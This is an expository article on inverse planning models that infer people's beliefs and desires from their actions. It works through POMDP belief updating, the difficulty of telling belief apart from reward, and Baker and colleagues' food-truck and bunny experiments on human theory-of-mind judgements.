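# Modeling people as agents with hidden-state ignorance in inverse planning

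## How the model works and what it assumes

Inverse planning means inferring what a person wants and believes from what they do. The observer starts with a model of how wants and beliefs lead to actions, then works out which wants and beliefs would make the observed actions sensible. Psychologists use the method to explain how people read one another. Economists estimate preferences from choices in much the same way, and inverse reinforcement learning in computer science is closely related. One family of inverse planning models makes an assumption that can be called hidden-state ignorance. Under this assumption, people can be unsure or wrong about parts of the world they can't see, and this is their only source of systematic mistakes. Apart from random slips, they reason and plan well from what they have seen.

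*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, a student who leaves his dorm on a Sunday morning and walks to the campus library, which is locked on Sundays. Several combinations of beliefs and desires could explain the walk. Presumably he wants a book and wrongly thinks the library is open. But he might also be nearly certain that it is closed, and need the book so badly that a slim chance justifies the walk. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and be heading for the night drop box. Desperation is a more believable explanation if Harold arrives at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday.

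### From seeing to acting

The standard model of someone who acts without seeing everything is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot that has to find its way around an office building when some corridors look like corners. A POMDP has six parts:

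- S, the states the world could be in (library open or locked, Harold in his room or at the door);
- A, the actions open to the person;
- T(s, a, s′), the dynamics: the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- R(s, a), the reward: a number for how much the person values taking action a in state s;
- Ω, the observations the person could make;
- O(s′, a, o), the observation rule: the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

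The model also has a starting belief b₀, the probability the person gives to each state before the episode begins, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The model starts with what the person can see. In the spatial scenes that Baker and colleagues use, the person notices everything in their line of sight that isn't blocked by a wall, with a small probability of overlooking something. Harold cannot see the library door from his room, so the state of its lock is hidden from him.

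Next the person updates the belief by Bayes' rule. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum applies the dynamics to the old belief, the factor in front gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. If the hidden fact does not change, like the state of a lock during a short walk, the sum reduces to the old probability, and the update multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the observation and rescales the results.

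Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an agent in a corridor of four cells, where the third cell is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent starts out thinking it is equally likely to be in any of the three plain cells. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. It now assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 to cells one, two and four. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Not seeing the goal has made the agent fairly sure that it is in cell four. A person in these models learns in the same way from what they don't see.

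Then the person acts. The immediate expected reward of an action is its reward averaged over the states the person thinks possible:

ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

A sensible planner also counts what comes later, so the full value of the action is

Q(b, a) = ρ(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′)

where b′ is the belief the person would hold after doing a and observing o, and V(b′) is the value of carrying on as well as possible from there. Looking around gets its worth from that last term. An action that earns nothing in itself can have a high Q because the person expects to choose better afterwards. There is no separate category of information-gathering in a POMDP, as Kaelbling and colleagues stress, since every action both changes the world and teaches the agent something.

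If people always took the action with the highest Q, one odd step would refute the model. The usual remedy is softmax choice:

P(a | b) = exp(β Q(b, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(b, a′))

The person picks an action at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best one when β is large. With β = 1 and two actions whose values differ by 2, the person picks the better one about 88 per cent of the time.

Psychologists read this formula as a description of slips, but economists read it differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) derives the same expression for a person who never slips but has small, passing reasons that the observer cannot see. If those reasons follow a particular bell-like distribution, the person's choices look like softmax from outside. The two readings can't be told apart from choice frequencies, so what a fitted model treats as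 noise may be the person's good reasons.

### Running the model backwards

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare the backward step with vision, where the brain works back from an image to the scene behind it. Both problems are ill-posed, meaning that many causes fit the same evidence, and both need strong prior knowledge. Bayes' rule says how that knowledge enters. For an observer who knows the true state of the world, and so knows what the person could see at each moment,

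P(b₀, R | a₁ … aₙ) ∝ P(b₀, R) · P(a₁ | b₁, R) · … · P(aₙ | bₙ, R)

The left-hand side is the joint posterior, the probability of each pairing of a starting belief with a reward, given the actions. For each pairing, the observer works out how the belief would have changed along the path, solves the planning problem, and finds how likely each action was. The observer then multiplies those likelihoods by the pairing's prior probability to get its score. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, extend the calculation to observers who also cannot see the whole scene and must infer what the person saw.

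Invented numbers for Harold show how belief and reward trade off. The walk has a utility of −2 for him, the book has a utility of either 2 or 20, and staying in has a utility of 0. He believes the library has either a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of being open, and β is 1. In the Sunday column, the observer starts with all four combinations of book value and belief equally likely. In the midnight column, the observer thinks it only 10 per cent likely that Harold expects the library to be open.

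| Harold's belief that it is open | Worth of the book | Value of walking | Chance that he walks | Posterior, Sunday morning | Posterior, Saturday midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 16 | almost 100% | 48% | 14% |
| 10% | 20 | 0 | 50% | 24% | 62% |
| 90% | 2 | −0.2 | 45% | 22% | 6% |
| 10% | 2 | −1.8 | 14% | 7% | 18% |

On Sunday morning, the observer assigns a probability of 24 per cent to an eager Harold who doubts the library is open and 22 per cent to a lukewarm Harold who expects it to be open. At midnight, the probability that Harold is desperate rises to 62 per cent. Harold's walk is the same in both columns, so the whole shift comes from the observer's prior assumptions. The table doesn't include the night drop box. An observer whose list of possible rewards leaves out returning a book will divide the probability among wrong explanations, and the posterior will still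 add up to one.

The calculation describes how people judge others well, at least when they are judging a student who is walking around a campus looking for a food truck. Whether it correctly infers what the student wants depends on whether the student resembles the agent in the model.

### Six assumptions about the person

Hidden-state ignorance comes down to six assumptions.

1. The person knows the dynamics. Harold knows which path leads to the library and how long it takes.
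2. The person knows the observation rule. Harold knows that a locked door and an unlocked one look alike from across the lawn, so he does not take a distant glimpse of the door as good news.
3. The person updates by Bayes' rule, without forgetting, wishful thinking or counting the same evidence twice.
4. The person gives the true state a probability above zero. Updating multiplies probabilities, so if the hidden fact does not change, a zero stays a zero whatever the person sees later.
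5. The person plans nearly optimally on the belief, with softmax slips and no other departures.
6. The person knows his or her own reward. Harold does not get to the shelf and discover that he never wanted the book.

If all six assumptions hold, a person makes systematic mistakes only because they started with a poor belief and have not yet seen enough to correct it.

The assumptions about dynamics and observation matter more than they appear to. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that averaging reward over a belief gives the agent's true expected reward because the agent has a correct model of the world, so its belief matches the true probabilities. This answers the concern that the agent seems to be rewarded merely for believing it is in a good state. The starting belief must also be accurate. If the model is wrong, the person may plan perfectly for a result that their actions will never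 produce. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) studies animals this way, as good planners whose models of the world may be wrong.

Near-optimal planning is the model's most demanding assumption. Baker and colleagues acknowledge in the 2017 paper that optimal planning in a POMDP is computationally intractable in general, although good approximations exist for small scenes like theirs. So the assumption can only mean that people come close in the cases at hand. The researchers defend it by arguing that walking to food, which takes effort, is an old problem for the species and one that people may well solve efficiently. They also concede that observers could expect good planning even in settings where others plan badly. The model could then be wrong about how people act even if it is right about how they interpret each other, and an observer trying to learn someone's actual reward needs it to be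 right about how people act.

Suppose Harold walks to the library again the next Sunday because he has forgotten that the door was locked last week. An observer who has ruled out forgetting must find another explanation. Harold may think the opening hours change from week to week, in which case his mistake came from ignorance. He may enjoy the walk, in which case he made no mistake. Or he may have chosen the walk through random error, in which case β is lower than it seemed. Each of these explanations fits both Sundays, and the observer cannot infer that he forgot.

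### What the observer knows about the starting belief

In the fixed-prior version of the model, the observer knows the starting belief and infers only the reward. This is reasonable when an experimenter has told the subject that a prize is equally likely to be in any of three boxes. In the free-prior version, the observer infers both the starting belief and the reward, as in the table above and in the 2011 and 2017 models of Baker and colleagues. Their 2009 models are simpler than either version because the agent sees everything, so its belief matches the world and the observer infers only its goal.

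Economists have mostly preferred to fix the belief by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's probabilities match the true ones. An analyst can then estimate those probabilities from data and attribute them to the person. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, finds it often "implausible in the extreme" because people forming expectations face the same difficulties as the economists who study them. Labour economists with large datasets still disagree about how much schooling raises earnings, so it is unlikely that every eighteen-year-old knows.

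A wrong assumption about what people believe can badly distort the preferences inferred from their choices. Manski describes young people deciding whether to stay in education. Suppose they ignore their own ability when they estimate what schooling will earn them, but the researcher assumes they take it into account. The researcher may then conclude from their choices that they do not care about the returns to schooling, when they actually expect different returns than the researcher assumed.

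Manski proposes asking people what they believe. Since the early 1990s, survey researchers have increasingly asked respondents to state probabilities for events such as losing a job, and such answers could supply the belief that the fixed-prior version needs. It can also help to fix the reward and infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that sets the server's reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, then uses the direction of the serves to infer what the player believes about the chances of winning. Inferring those beliefs still required some restrictions on their form.

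### Ignorance and false belief

A person can fail to know a hidden state in two ways. In ignorance, the person's belief is spread across the possibilities. For example, Harold has no idea whether the library opens on Sundays and gives it even odds. In false belief, the person is confident of something untrue. In the standard example, someone moves an object without the person seeing. A woman leaves her keys in a drawer, and her flatmate moves them to a shelf while she is out. When she comes home, she walks straight to the drawer.

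Both cases fit the six assumptions. The woman saw the keys go into the drawer, knows that objects usually stay where people leave them, and has observed nothing since. She might reasonably assign a probability of 0.98 to the keys being in the drawer. She updates her beliefs correctly, but she is wrong because she hasn't seen everything that happened.

Ignorance and false belief tend to produce different behaviour, which helps the observer tell them apart. Kaelbling and colleagues show that an agent with a spread-out belief generally expects less reward than a confident one, because it cannot fit its action to the state. It will therefore give up some reward to find out more, up to the value of the information. An ignorant person checks, asks, or takes the route with the better view, while someone with a false belief sees no need to, goes directly to the wrong place, and changes course abruptly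 on arrival. The change of course also provides a test of the model. If the woman opens the drawer, finds it empty and keeps searching it for ten minutes, a wrong starting belief no longer explains her behaviour.

The free-prior version also lets the observer attribute a much wider range of false beliefs. If the prior is fixed, the observer may attribute confidence in the drawer only if the woman's history supports it, whereas a free prior allows any confident error that leaves the truth a nonzero probability. The observer can then explain many strange actions by assuming that the person was sure enough of something false.

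### One choice, two unknowns

The difficulty shows up in a single decision. Someone can have an option worth v for certain, or give it up for an option out of sight that is worth u if it is there and nothing if it is not. The person thinks it is there with probability p, and goes. Leaving slips aside, the observer learns that

p · u > v

and nothing more. If v is 4, the person may value the unseen option at 5 and be 90 per cent sure of it, or value it at 100 and think the chance only 5 per cent. The inequality does have some content. Since p cannot exceed 1, u must be greater than v, so the person would prefer the unseen option if both were in plain view. How much more the person values it remains open, and so does p.

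More data of the same kind does not help much, because belief and reward affect the choice only through their product, p · u, and an observer cannot separate them by watching the same choice repeatedly. Raising v until the person switches gives the exact value of p · u. Watching the choice a thousand times gives its frequency, and under softmax choice the log odds of going are β(p · u − v). Rawat and Rust start from the general fact that an observer can infer differences in value between actions from choice probabilities, but not how the person arrived at those values.

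Manski gives a richer example from experimental economics. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which many economists took as evidence of a taste for fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer. Three are selfish and care only about their own payoff, while the other three care equally about both players' payoffs. Within each group, the types hold different beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. Four of the six types do best by offering exactly half, and two of those four are selfish proposers who expect responders to reject low offers. The third selfish type, who believes that an offer of nothing has a 50% chance of acceptance, offers a quarter, and the remaining fair-minded type offers two-thirds. The hidden state here is how the responder will react. An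 observer who doesn't know what proposers believe about it can't tell whether they offer half out of concern for the responder or fear of rejection.

### Identification

The underlying question is whether unlimited data would leave only one possible answer, which is a question of identification. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) separates identification from statistical inference, which concerns the errors that come from small samples. A larger sample fixes those errors but not a failure of identification. He also objects to treating identification as a yes-or-no matter, since data may confine an answer to a range without determining it exactly, as with the inequality u > v. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but give others less reason to believe the result, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

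Some ambiguity is harmless, so a claim of identification has to state which answers count as the same. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines this precisely. A rule that maps rewards to behaviour determines the reward up to a set of transformations if two rewards lead to the same behaviour exactly when one of those transformations turns one into the other. The simplest harmless ambiguity is a change of units. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every softmax probability unchanged, so the scale of the rewards has no meaning until β is fixed.

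Other ambiguities are more serious. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the simplest one. If the reward is the same for every action in every state, all behaviour is optimal, so an observer who assumes only optimality can never rule out that the person wants nothing. Assuming softmax choice helps, because someone with a constant reward would then act at random, and consistent behaviour is evidence against a constant reward.

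A subtler ambiguity survives softmax. Choose any function h over states and replace the reward r by

r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ h(s′) T(s, a, s′) − h(s)

The person now gets a bonus for entering a state and loses it on leaving. The bonuses cancel along any path, so the behaviour stays exactly the same. Rawat and Rust stress that the bonuses stop cancelling when the dynamics change, because they were based on the old dynamics. Two rewards that predicted the same action in every past case then predict different actions.

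A rough count of unknowns shows why hidden-state ignorance is still attractive. Rawat and Rust calculate that an unrestricted model with ten states and three actions has 321 unknowns, 300 of which are the person's beliefs about the dynamics, while the observed choice probabilities supply only 20 numbers. If both the person and the observer know the dynamics, those 300 unknowns disappear. A free starting belief over the ten states adds nine unknowns, and a fixed one adds none. These counts don't prove that the model is identified, though. In the choice between v and the unseen option, a single unknown probability was enough to prevent the observer from inferring the reward.

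Observers usually infer what someone values to act on the answer in a new setting, so they need to account for what the person didn't know. This isn't necessary for predicting the same choice in the same setting. The person who valued the unseen option at 5 and the person who valued it at 100 behaved alike while it was out of sight, but once they see it, one will pay up to 5 for it and the other up to 100. A friend who takes Harold's walk as a sign of great need might drive him to the library next Sunday, even though he only needed to know the opening hours.

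Changing the setting can also solve this problem. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that watching an agent under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics identifies its reward up to a constant. When states are hidden, the observer can change what the person can see. Once the person can see whether the hidden option is there, p is 1 or 0, and if it is there, their next choice depends only on u and v.

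## Food trucks behind a building: inferring beliefs and desires from a walk

A student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks visit his campus, one Korean (K), one Lebanese (L) and one Mexican (M), but there are only two parking spots, so at most two can come on the same day. From his door he can see K in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past K and around the building, finds L there, turns back and eats at K.

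People who watched this scene in an experiment judged that he wanted Mexican food most, although no Mexican truck appears in it. He walked past K, so he was hoping for something better. He turned down L as soon as he saw it. That leaves M, and he must have thought there was a fair chance of finding it behind the building. Baker and colleagues used walks like this one in their 2011 experiment to test whether the free-prior version of the model would match people's judgements.

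### The walks and the ratings

The volunteers watched short animations of the student moving across a grid. Baker and colleagues varied where he started, which way he went, the shape of the building, whether there were one or two trucks, and whether the animation stopped when he first saw the far spot or after he had eaten. From the 180 combinations, they dropped the paths that ran through a building and the completed paths that did not end at a truck, which left 78. Grey shading showed the volunteers what the student could not see at each step.

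After each animation, the volunteers rated how much the student liked each truck on a seven-point scale. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before he set off, that the far spot held L, M or nothing. The truck labels changed at random between animations, and each student had a new name, so that the volunteers wouldn't carry over conclusions about an earlier student.

Six women and eleven men from a subject pool at MIT took part, and the researchers excluded one person who had misunderstood the instructions. Many of the other 16 said afterwards that the animations that stopped midway had confused them, so the 2011 analysis covers only the 54 scenarios in which the student had finished eating. Baker and colleagues' 2017 paper describes 78 scenarios and the same numbers of women and men, one of whom had also misunderstood the instructions. These are apparently the same ratings, analysed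 again with the interrupted walks included. For this experiment, the 2017 paper therefore compares the model with better rivals on the old data, and its results are not a replication.

In the model, each step subtracts 1 from the student's reward, and eating at a truck adds whatever that truck is worth to him. The 2011 version uses a grid of seven possible values for each truck, from −20 to 100, and a similar grid of starting beliefs.

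The parameter ν is the chance that the student overlooks something in plain view, and the model fitted the raters' judgements best with ν at 0.1. The student never mistakes one truck for another in this model. If he overlooks a truck, his belief stays as it was, so overlooking only prolongs his ignorance.

The noise term weakens some of the observer's conclusions. Suppose M is in the far spot, and the student comes around the corner and goes back to K. Without ν, and ignoring slips, he must like K better. With ν at 0.1, he may have missed M. But the chance that he missed it falls with each step he spends in view of the truck, to one in a thousand after three steps, and someone who had hoped for M would normally look again before giving up.

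### What a detour reveals

A constructed example shows how much an observer can learn from such a walk. K is right beside the student and is worth v to him. The far spot is d steps away, and each step lowers his utility by 1. M is worth r to him, and he thinks it has probability m of being at the far spot. If he doesn't find it there, he will come back to K.

Eating at K straight away is worth v. Going to look is worth

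m(r − d) + (1 − m)(v − 2d)

because he walks one way if M is there and both ways if it isn't. Looking is the better choice when

m(r − v + d) > 2d

With v = 50 and d = 10, this requires r to be above 40 + 20/m. Since m is a probability and cannot exceed 1, r must be above 60 whatever he believes. The observer can be sure that he prefers M to K by more than the 10 steps it takes to get there.

If he finds L in the far spot and turns back, his starting belief no longer matters, because he can now see what is there. Going back to K is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to him, so L must be worth less than 40. The observer can then infer the whole ranking, M over K over L, without knowing m.

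The walk doesn't show how much he wants M. The middle column of this table gives the smallest r that would justify the walk at different values of m. The last column does the same for a second scene, in which K is worth 65 and the far spot is only 5 steps away.

| Probability m that M is there | Smallest r if v = 50 and d = 10 | Smallest r if v = 65 and d = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 65 | 72.5 |
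| 0.5 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 140 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 240 | 160 |

A student who is certain of finding M and values it at 61 takes the same walk as one who values it at 250 but sees only a one-in-ten chance of finding it. The grid of possible rewards rules out some of these combinations before the observer has seen anything. If no truck can be worth more than 100, as in the 2011 model, then the first scene requires m to be at least a third. Baker and colleagues reasonably chose the range to suit the size of their campus, but a different ceiling would have allowed different beliefs.

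An observer who can change the scene can do better. The student is indifferent between going and staying when

v = r − d(2/m − 1)

On a graph of v against d, this is a straight line that starts at r and falls more steeply the less he expects to find M. Two points on the line determine both unknowns. Suppose he is indifferent at v = 50 when the far spot is 10 steps away, and at v = 65 when it is 5 steps away. The line falls by 3 for each step, so 2/m − 1 = 3 and m = 0.5. Extending the line back to d = 0 gives r = 80. This is the only row of the table where the two columns agree.

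This works because he has to walk back only if M is missing. He expects to walk (2 − m)d steps, so moving the far spot changes the value of the trip at a rate that depends on his belief and not on how much he likes M. The earlier choice between a sure option and an unseen one involved no return trip, so it depended only on the product of belief and reward.

The calculation depends on several assumptions. The student's belief has to stay the same while the observer changes the scene. If the student finds the far spot empty on Monday, he will probably expect less of it on Tuesday, and the two points will then lie on different lines. He may also think that trucks prefer some spots to others, in which case moving the far spot changes m as well as d. K has to stay where it is while he is away, and be worth coming back to. The walk must give him no other benefit, such as fresh air. People also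 make mistakes, so the observer has to find each indifference point from repeated choices, as the setting at which the student goes about half the time.

To infer the belief, the observer must also know the cost of a step in the same units as v. Suppose the observer varies v by discounting the food at K, and so measures it in money, but doesn't know what a step costs the student. If a step costs c, the line falls by c(2/m − 1) per step. A slope of 3 then fits a student who gives M an even chance if a step costs 1, or one who is certain M is there if a step costs 3. The starting point of the line still gives r, but the observer can no longer infer the belief. Misjudging the distance to the far spot would distort the slope in much the same way. The observer can find the cost of walking by putting K in plain view at various distances and seeing how far the student will go for it. But the same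 method applied to M would reveal r directly, without hiding anything.

In the 2017 paper, Baker and colleagues also imagine adding a window to the wall that the student can look through but not climb through. Their model predicts that he will sometimes go to the window first if it is close enough. The window would also help an observer measure m, because a student who is certain that M is there gains nothing by looking.

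### Which simpler models fail

To see which parts of the model matter, Baker and colleagues compared it with versions that leave something out. In one, the student already knows where every truck is. In another, his starting belief never changes, whatever he sees. In a third, added in 2017, he doesn't mind how far he walks. The 2017 paper also tests a model that predicts the ratings directly from the student's movements, without representing his mind.

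The next table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the raters' average judgements. A correlation of 1 means that predictions and ratings rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means that they have no such relation. For the 2017 figures, the researchers repeatedly fitted each model to a random part of the scenarios and tested it on the rest, so that no model gained an unfair advantage from having many adjustable numbers.

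| Model | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Student never updates his belief | 0.61 | 0.39 | not tested | not tested |
| Walking is free | not tested | not tested | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only | not tested | not tested | 0.62 | 0.77 |

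If the student knows where every truck is, he has no reason to walk around the building and come back. A model that assumes he knows this can only explain the detour as random error, and it infers that he likes wherever he ends up. Its predictions about his beliefs are just the trucks' true locations. These predictions are almost unrelated to the ratings, so the raters were not just reporting the locations they could see.

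A model in which the student never updates his beliefs has a similar problem. Something changes his mind when he rounds the corner, but since he can't learn anything there, the model can explain the change only with an unlikely starting belief.

The free-walking model fails on beliefs because an observer can infer the strength of someone's belief from a detour only if walking farther carries a penalty. Without one, the condition for going to look reduces to m(r − v) > 0, so if he prefers M to K, any chance of finding M justifies the trip. The walk then shows that he prefers M to K, but not whether he thought M likely or barely possible.

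Baker and colleagues sort their scenarios into seven types, such as going straight to K, or checking the far spot and coming back. Nearly all the variation in the desire ratings lies between these types. Within a type, the full model's predictions had no detectable relation to the ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07, with a confidence interval that includes zero). The high overall correlation for desires, 0.91, is therefore good evidence that people rank the trucks as the model does after these seven types of walk, but not that they work out how much more a student must want his lunch if he walks a few steps further for it. In 2011 the researchers had pointed to pairs of scenes in which a longer walk changed the strength of the inferences about both beliefs and desires, but over the larger set, the details of the layout hardly affected the desire ratings.

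The belief ratings varied with the layout, and the model captured some of that variation, with a partial correlation of 0.28 within scenario types. The model's predictions varied about three times as much for beliefs as for desires. This fits the constructed example, in which the ranking of the trucks could be inferred reliably but the student's confidence could not.

Baker and colleagues give a more everyday reason why beliefs are harder to judge than desires. A woman who wants a drink reaches for the glass, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in it. The researchers also don't claim that people consider every pairing of belief and desire at once. A rater might first assume that the student has no particular expectation, work out what he wants from the whole path, and then work out what he must have believed. For walks this simple, that shortcut could give much the same answers.

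### The heuristic that did as well on beliefs

The movement-cue model is the most serious rival to the full model. It predicts each rating from how far the student moved towards a truck, how far he moved towards the alternatives, and the raters' general leaning towards each answer. It has five adjustable weights for desires and five for beliefs. It doesn't represent what the student can see or treat him as planning his route. Yet it predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model, at 0.77 against 0.78.

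Baker and colleagues reply that the heuristic is badly calibrated. Most of its predictions fall into two tight clusters, roughly one for students who went to look and one for students who did not. It also predicted desire ratings worse than every other model. Since the full model accounts for both belief and desire ratings with the same mechanism, they take the results as support for joint inference.

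That argument is fair for the experiment as a whole, but it does not show that the raters considered what the student had seen when they judged his beliefs. A rater could have used a crude rule like "he went to the far spot, so he expected something good there" and come about as close to the average rating. To rule that out, Baker and colleagues needed a task where this rule would give the wrong answer.

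### Working out where the carts are

In the second experiment of the 2017 paper, three food carts, Afghani (A), Burmese (B) and Colombian (C), stand in spots to the north, west and east. The raters can't see which cart is where, but the person looking for lunch can, once a spot comes into view. The raters know that he prefers A to B and B to C, and that he will search until he has found the best cart that is open. C is always open, while A and B may each be closed. There are six ways to arrange the carts and four combinations of open and closed, which makes 24 possible worlds.

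On one path, the person starts where he can see only the north spot. He walks until the west spot comes into view, then goes back and eats in the north. This is enough to locate all three carts:

- The north cart can't be A. If A were open he would have stayed there, and if it were closed he could not have come back to eat at it.
- It can't be C either. One of the better carts would then still be out of sight in the east, possibly open, and he would have gone to check.
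- So the north cart is B. If C were in the west, he would have gone on to look for A in the east. He turned back, so A must be in the west, and closed.
- That leaves C in the east, where neither he nor the raters ever saw it.

Both the raters and the model overwhelmingly favored this arrangement. Their preference was weaker when the path was ambiguous. If the person goes straight to the north cart, A is probably there, but his path doesn't indicate where B and C are. If he looks north and then eats in the west, A is probably in the west, though he may have found A closed in the north and settled for B.

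Baker and colleagues recruited 200 people online and analysed data from 176, because a server error lost the rest. Each participant rated all six arrangements on 19 paths. The full model's cross-validated correlation with the average ratings was 0.91. The correlation was 0.63 for the model in which the person already knows everything, 0.46 for the free-walking model, and 0.61 for the movement-cue heuristic, which this time had 48 adjustable weights. The intervals around the figures for these three alternatives are wide, but the heuristic's success on beliefs in the first experiment clearly did not carry over to this task, which required reasoning about what someone had seen and what he still hoped to find.

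The experiment also tests the reverse inference, in which the observer knows the person's preferences and uses his behaviour to learn about the world. People often do this, for instance when they see someone leave a shop empty-handed and conclude that it has sold out.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that the person searches sensibly, though. Suppose C is in the north, A is closed in the west, and B is open in the east. The person is too tired for another walk and goes back to eat at C. An observer who rules out giving up early will wrongly place B in the north and C in the east, because they treat a choice caused by tiredness as evidence about where the carts are.

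### Children who watch a rabbit look for fruit

The ability to make these inferences seems to develop gradually. Richardson, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences*, compare the task to solving one equation with two unknowns. They showed 103 children aged three to six, and 54 adults, an animated film about a hungry bunny. Three fruits fall from a tree and roll away. One stops in plain sight, one ends up behind a wall, and the third rolls off the platform and disappears. In the most important version, the bunny walks past the visible fruit, looks behind the wall, and comes back to eat the fruit he had passed.

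Adults tended to say that his favourite was the missing fruit, while most of the three- and four-year-olds chose the fruit he ate. The children's answers correlated best with a model that uses only the outcome (0.90) and less well with one that infers beliefs and desires together (0.72). Adults' answers correlated best with the joint model (0.94). A model with desires but no beliefs did almost as well (0.92), since two of the three versions of the film can be understood without thinking about beliefs.

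Richardson and colleagues offer several explanations for the change with age. Older children may be better at reasoning about minds, or better at looking past the striking fact of what the bunny ate. They may also have come to expect others to act efficiently. A child who doesn't expect efficiency has no reason to find a detour puzzling, so doesn't look for a belief that would explain it.

### Five walks that made no sense

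Five of the 78 food-truck walks had no rational explanation. In these, the student starts to the right of the building and walks around its left side to check the far spot, although going around the right side is shorter. No belief about the trucks or preference among them makes the longer route sensible, because the shorter one leads to the same spot.

The model still assigns such a walk a small probability, because softmax choice allows for slips. If the left-hand route is four steps longer and β is 1, he has about a 2 per cent chance of setting off to the left. After one step he could still save two steps by turning around, and he has about a 12 per cent chance of carrying on. The probability of both slips is about one in 500. The slips reduce the walk's probability by the same factor under every pairing of belief and desire that sends him to the far spot, so his choice of route doesn't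 help the observer choose between those pairings.

In 2011, Baker and colleagues plotted these walks with the rest and noted that the walks accounted for most of the largest gaps between the model and the raters. In 2017 they left all five out and analysed the 73 that could be interpreted as rational. The exclusion is defensible because their theory concerns how people explain sensible behaviour, and their criterion was clear and did not depend on the ratings. But the 2017 fit describes only the walks that ignorance and preference can explain.

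The student may go the long way because he doesn't know about the shorter path, goes left every day out of habit, wants to walk in the sun, or hopes to run into a friend. An observer who considers only hidden trucks and lunch preferences can't represent any of these reasons and has to treat the choice as a mistake. If the observer estimates β from real walks, enough choices like this will lower the estimate. The observer will then draw weaker conclusions from everyone's detours, including those of people who were looking for a Mexican truck.

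Experimenters can identify such cases in advance only when they draw the paths themselves, not when they study real people. Many mistakes will also go unnoticed because some belief happens to fit them. If the habitual left-turner had started on the other side of the building, the left-hand route would have been shorter, and his walk would have looked like a well-planned search.

### Agreement with observers and accuracy about people

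The students in these experiments were animated figures, and Baker and colleagues produced their paths by combining starting points, routes and buildings. The figures had no beliefs, so an observer's judgments about what they believed could not be right or wrong. A correlation of 0.91 measures how closely the model agrees with the average human rater.

Matching human judgments is the right test for a theory of how people understand one another, but the model and the human observers can agree and both be wrong. Suppose a student walks around the building every day to get some air before eating at K. Human observers would probably infer that he was hoping for a Mexican truck. The model would make the same mistaken inference and score well because it matched theirs.

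The fitted parameters have the same limitation. Baker and colleagues chose β to match the raters' judgements, and in the 2017 analysis of the first experiment the best value was 2.5. That value describes how reliably the raters seem to expect a student to pick the better option, not how reliably students do. Correlation is also a loose measure of agreement, because it would still have been perfect if the raters had given every belief half the probability that the model did.

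One argument in the 2017 paper suggests that there may be predictable cases in which a model agrees with human observers but is inaccurate. Psychologists have collected many demonstrations of people violating the rules of expected utility, and audiences find them surprising. Baker and colleagues think this surprise is evidence that people intuitively expect one another to be rational. If they are right, observers will tend to explain away irrational behaviour by crediting others with suitable beliefs and desires. A model that matches those observers well will make the same mistake, and its agreement with them will not reveal the error.

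More recent work in this line still measures a model's success by its fit with human judgements. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) replaces the campus with a harder task, a puzzle in which an agent needs keys to get through locked doors and some objects are hidden. People watch the agent and judge its goals and beliefs. A model that infers plans and beliefs together fits those judgements much better than either pure logical deduction or a model that leaves out how the agent's plans serve its goals.

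Testing the model's accuracy would require real walkers whose beliefs and rewards the experimenter knows. In a simple design based on the detour calculation, volunteers could earn a fixed sum for a nearby token and a larger sum for a token that might be behind a wall, and the experimenter could tell them the odds. The experimenter would give the model only their paths and check whether it recovered the sums and the odds. To test the model on beliefs the walkers formed themselves, the experimenter could ask each walker before the walk how likely the token was to be behind the wall, and compare the answer with the model's inference.

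## Bus engine replacement: a proof that rewards can be recovered

If an observer knows what a person believed at every step, they only have to infer the reward. Choi and Kim (2011) describe two such situations in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*. In one, the observer has the person's whole policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations. For example, engineers who design a spoken dialogue system may have written down what it should do in each situation without knowing which reward would make those actions best.

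In the other situation, the observer has a record of what the person did and saw. If the observer also knows the person's starting belief, the dynamics and the observation rule, they can reconstruct the belief behind each action by applying Bayes' rule one step at a time. This is the fixed-prior version of the model.

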